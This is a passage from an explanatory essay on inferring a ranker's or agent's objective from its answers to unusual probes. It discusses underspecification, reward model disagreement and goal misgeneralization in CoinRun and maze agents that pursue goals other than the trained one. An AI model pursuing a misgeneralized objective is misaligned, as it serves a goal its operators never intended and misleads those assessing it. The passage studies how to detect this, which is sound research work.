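where J is the spread between categories of images divided by the spread within them. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from warping, which distorts shape. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture after all. However, Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, so matching the damage may not account for the whole difference. Their measure also depends on a particular set of handcrafted image features. The question of ordinary reliance remains open, even though researchers can alter the photographs however they like.

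### Fixed rankers and re-optimizing rankers

A trained ranker usually stays the same until its operator updates it. Suppose an operator trains the article rater to maximize clicks, and readers click in proportion to 0.3 × accuracy + 0.7 × prominence. Training produces a rater with w = 0.3. Later, readers become more careful, and their clicks follow 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × prominence. A rater that re-optimized would move to w = 0.6, but the fixed rater still scores every probe with w = 0.3.

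Probes can therefore reveal this rater's scoring function without revealing that its training rewarded clicks. An outsider may correctly report that the present version favours prominence, but that description will probably not fit the next version. The same problem arose with the feed that hooks calm users, where a planner and a short-sighted ranker differed only in how they responded to a redesign.

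The outsider has to compare versions, because more probes of the same version won't help. Even then, a shift from 0.3 to 0.6 after readers changed their habits could have happened because the operator retrained the rater on clicks or because somebody decided to give accuracy more weight.

### Answers that training never settled

Training can also leave the answer to a probe to chance. Suppose the rater's score is a × accuracy + b × prominence, and the operator trains it to reproduce each article's accuracy. Accuracy and prominence happen to be equal in every training article, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one in proportion to the error times its feature. Because the two features are equal, both weights change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value.

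| Starting weights (a, b) | Final weights (a, b) | Score of (9, 2) | Score of (3, 8) | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 6.9 | 4.5 | Accurate article |
| 0.1, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 | 4.1 | 6.5 | Careless article |

The two copies give every training article the same score, and they disagree on the probe only because of where they started.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They retrained models, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. They then ran stress tests that compared a model's performance on different subgroups, used altered data such as noisy images,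 or checked whether editing a single input changed the output unexpectedly. Models that had done equally well on ordinary data diverged on stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which the training data favour the wrong feature. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so every good copy would be expected to use them. Underspecified training produces copies whose faults differ from one another.

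Reward models, which score a language model's answers, are similar to rankers. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that had similar accuracy on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, two models built on different pretraining runs chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found large differences in the scores that ten reward models trained on the same data gave to identical answers. This is weaker evidence about rankings, because models that use different scales can still put every answer in the same order.

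Copies sometimes fall into distinct groups rather than varying gradually. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes the copies formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low, so the average accuracy described few of them.

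For a weighted average, even a chance result is informative about the copy that produced it. The first copy in the table, for example, gives accuracy more weight than prominence on both ordinary articles and probes. A neural network is more flexible, so its scores for very unusual articles may have little connection with its scores for ordinary ones, just as scoring functions can agree on any finite set of probes and still differ on other articles.

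### Coherent answers that training did not ask for

Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. The CoinRun agent still jumped over obstacles competently on its way past the coin. If it had lost its skills as well, its behavior would not have shown that it had any goal.

Langosco and colleagues propose a test to distinguish agents that pursue a goal from agents that don't. It compares the probability of the observed behaviour if the agent is pursuing a goal, averaged over the goals it might have, with the probability of the same behaviour under a mixture of policies that pursue no goal. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old location had a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed, while one that had memorized a route and moved randomly elsewhere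 had a 7 percent probability. This directly tests whether the agent pursues some objective on an unusual input, but the only possible goals were squares of the grid. Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The training reward did not favour colour over shape.

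In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, and most of the agents then learned a second goal. They later tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair. They gave every object a score for each agent, as in the Bradley–Terry model. For 89.73 percent of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

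The agents' choices were fairly coherent, but the scores reflected their whole training history. Features of the first goal kept their value after training on the second, even when the second goal lacked them. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what happened with the yellow gem. The study covers only simple mazes, with one seed for each agent.

These results support the premise that an objective can extend to unusual inputs. They don't show that the same objective governs ordinary behaviour, because the training mazes contained only one object, so the 108 agents never had to choose between two during training.

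### Probes close to ordinary inputs

An investigator can look for a switching rule by moving from ordinary inputs to unusual ones in steps. For the article rater, one series of probes compares (5 + k, 5 − k) with (5 − k, 5 + k) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the rater has a fixed weight w on accuracy, the first article leads by 2k(2w − 1) points. The size of the lead grows with k, but the same side wins at every step.

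The switching rater puts (4, 6) above (6, 4) because it ranks articles with a gap of two points by prominence. At the next step it puts (7, 3) above (3, 7). This reversal rules out every weighted average with a fixed w and shows roughly where the rule changes. If there is no reversal, the outsider has more reason to apply the answer to ordinary articles. But a rule triggered by something else, such as the age of the account submitting the articles, would affect every step equally, so the steps would not reveal it.

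Naturally occurring disagreements avoid that problem. A famous outlet may publish a careless report on the same day that an obscure one publishes a good one, and nothing marks either report as a test. The switching rater would still switch, because it responds to the gap between the features, regardless of who submitted the article. But natural cases give the investigator less control. An obscure outlet's report may have reached the list only because a famous outlet linked to it, and the ranker may be rewarding the link.

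Another check is to use the inferred objective to predict ordinary rankings that the investigator hasn't used yet. Someone who inferred from (9, 2) and (3, 8) that the switching rater rewards accuracy would expect it to rank (8, 6) above (7, 7). It ranks them the other way, which reveals the mistake. More lists like A, B, C would not reveal it, because every value of w gives the same ranking for them. If the rater makes Bradley–Terry errors, though, even these lists can help, because the accuracy and prominence raters reverse A and B at different rates.

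Testing whether answers to unusual inputs reveal the ordinary objective requires predictions about ordinary inputs. Brown and Young's held-out pairs were of the same unfamiliar kind as the pairs they used for fitting, so their 89.73 percent result shows that answers to probes predict one another, not that they predict ordinary behaviour.

### Retraining the ranker

An operator can test whether an answer is an accident by retraining the ranker with different seeds and repeating the probe. If the copies disagree, the training did not determine the answer. A few copies may agree by chance. If each copy is equally likely to follow either of two rules, five copies will all agree one time in 16.

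The stage of training that the operator repeats also matters. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small language models on geometric statements about cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two groups. Accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7 to 50 percent, although the final pretraining losses were all within 5 percent of one another.

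When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each, the results for most of them varied much less than the results across different pretrained models. *Helping or Herding?* also found that reward models disagreed most when their pretraining seeds differed. An operator who repeats only the fine-tuning could therefore mistake a chance effect of pretraining for a stable result.

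Agreement between copies also has a limited meaning. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents misgeneralized consistently across several seeds, so the tendency to move right was not an accident, but the reward was not for moving right. If copies disagree, the deployed copy's answer may still describe that copy correctly. Outsiders usually can't retrain a commercial ranker. They can repeat their probes when the operator releases a new version, but the operator may have changed much more than the seed.

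### Access to scores, training records and internals

Scores can make the argument from probes unnecessary. Article A scores 8 + w under any weighted average, so an exact score of 8.4 shows that w = 0.4 without any unusual input. The switching rater would give A a score of 8, which implies w = 0, and (9, 2) a score of 9, which implies w = 1, so no single fixed weight produces both scores. This calculation assumes that the score is a weighted average, and w can't be found from article B's score, which is 6 for every w.

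Training records show what the operator optimized, which probes of a fixed ranker cannot show. They also show how often the training data separated the rival objectives. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why this frequency matters. Suppose total rewards run from 0 to 1, and a share α of the training cases separates the intended goal from a rival. An agent that pursues the rival perfectly loses at most α on average. When α ≤ ε, training that stops within ε of the best possible result may therefore settle on the rival.

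The share of training examples that must separate the intended goal from its rival varies from case to case. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced misgeneralization in CoinRun by placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level. But when Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze, it kept heading for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of the training mazes. When the rival goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, separating the two in about 1 percent of the mazes was enough.

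They also tested training methods that concentrate on cases where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, including those where a rival goal fails. In the corner maze, the methods worked when only 1 percent of the original mazes distinguished the goals. In a harder task with keys and chests, one method did worse than standard training because it estimated the shortfall badly. An operator could use such methods to make a ranker's answers to probes reflect the intended objective, but an outsider examining a finished ranker could not.

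The order and content of training can also be informative. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. They fitted it only to agents with one training goal, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two.

A ranker's internals may contain information that its ordinary outputs don't. Most of Yang and Park's models did well on new examples of the kind used in fine-tuning, with a median accuracy of 89 percent, whether or not they could handle mixed examples. When the researchers copied a good model's internal representations into two poor ones, accuracy on mixed examples rose to 28 and 27 percent. Training the poor models to imitate the good one's outputs left them at about 7 percent. However, inspecting the representations is less reliable than copying them. A simple test of the representations before fine-tuning placed only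 7 of the 15 best models in its top tenth.

Models that behave alike can also differ internally. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined small language models trained on the same text in the same order but from different random starting weights. The models developed a similar ability to interpret ambiguous words, but the components most involved were in different layers. An investigator who locates an objective in one model may therefore have to search for it again in another.

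A component that seems to represent value may not control behaviour. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had an "actor", which chose its moves, and a "critic", which estimated future reward during training. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin there made no noticeable difference. An investigator who inferred the agent's objective from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the permeable wall, but it never did.
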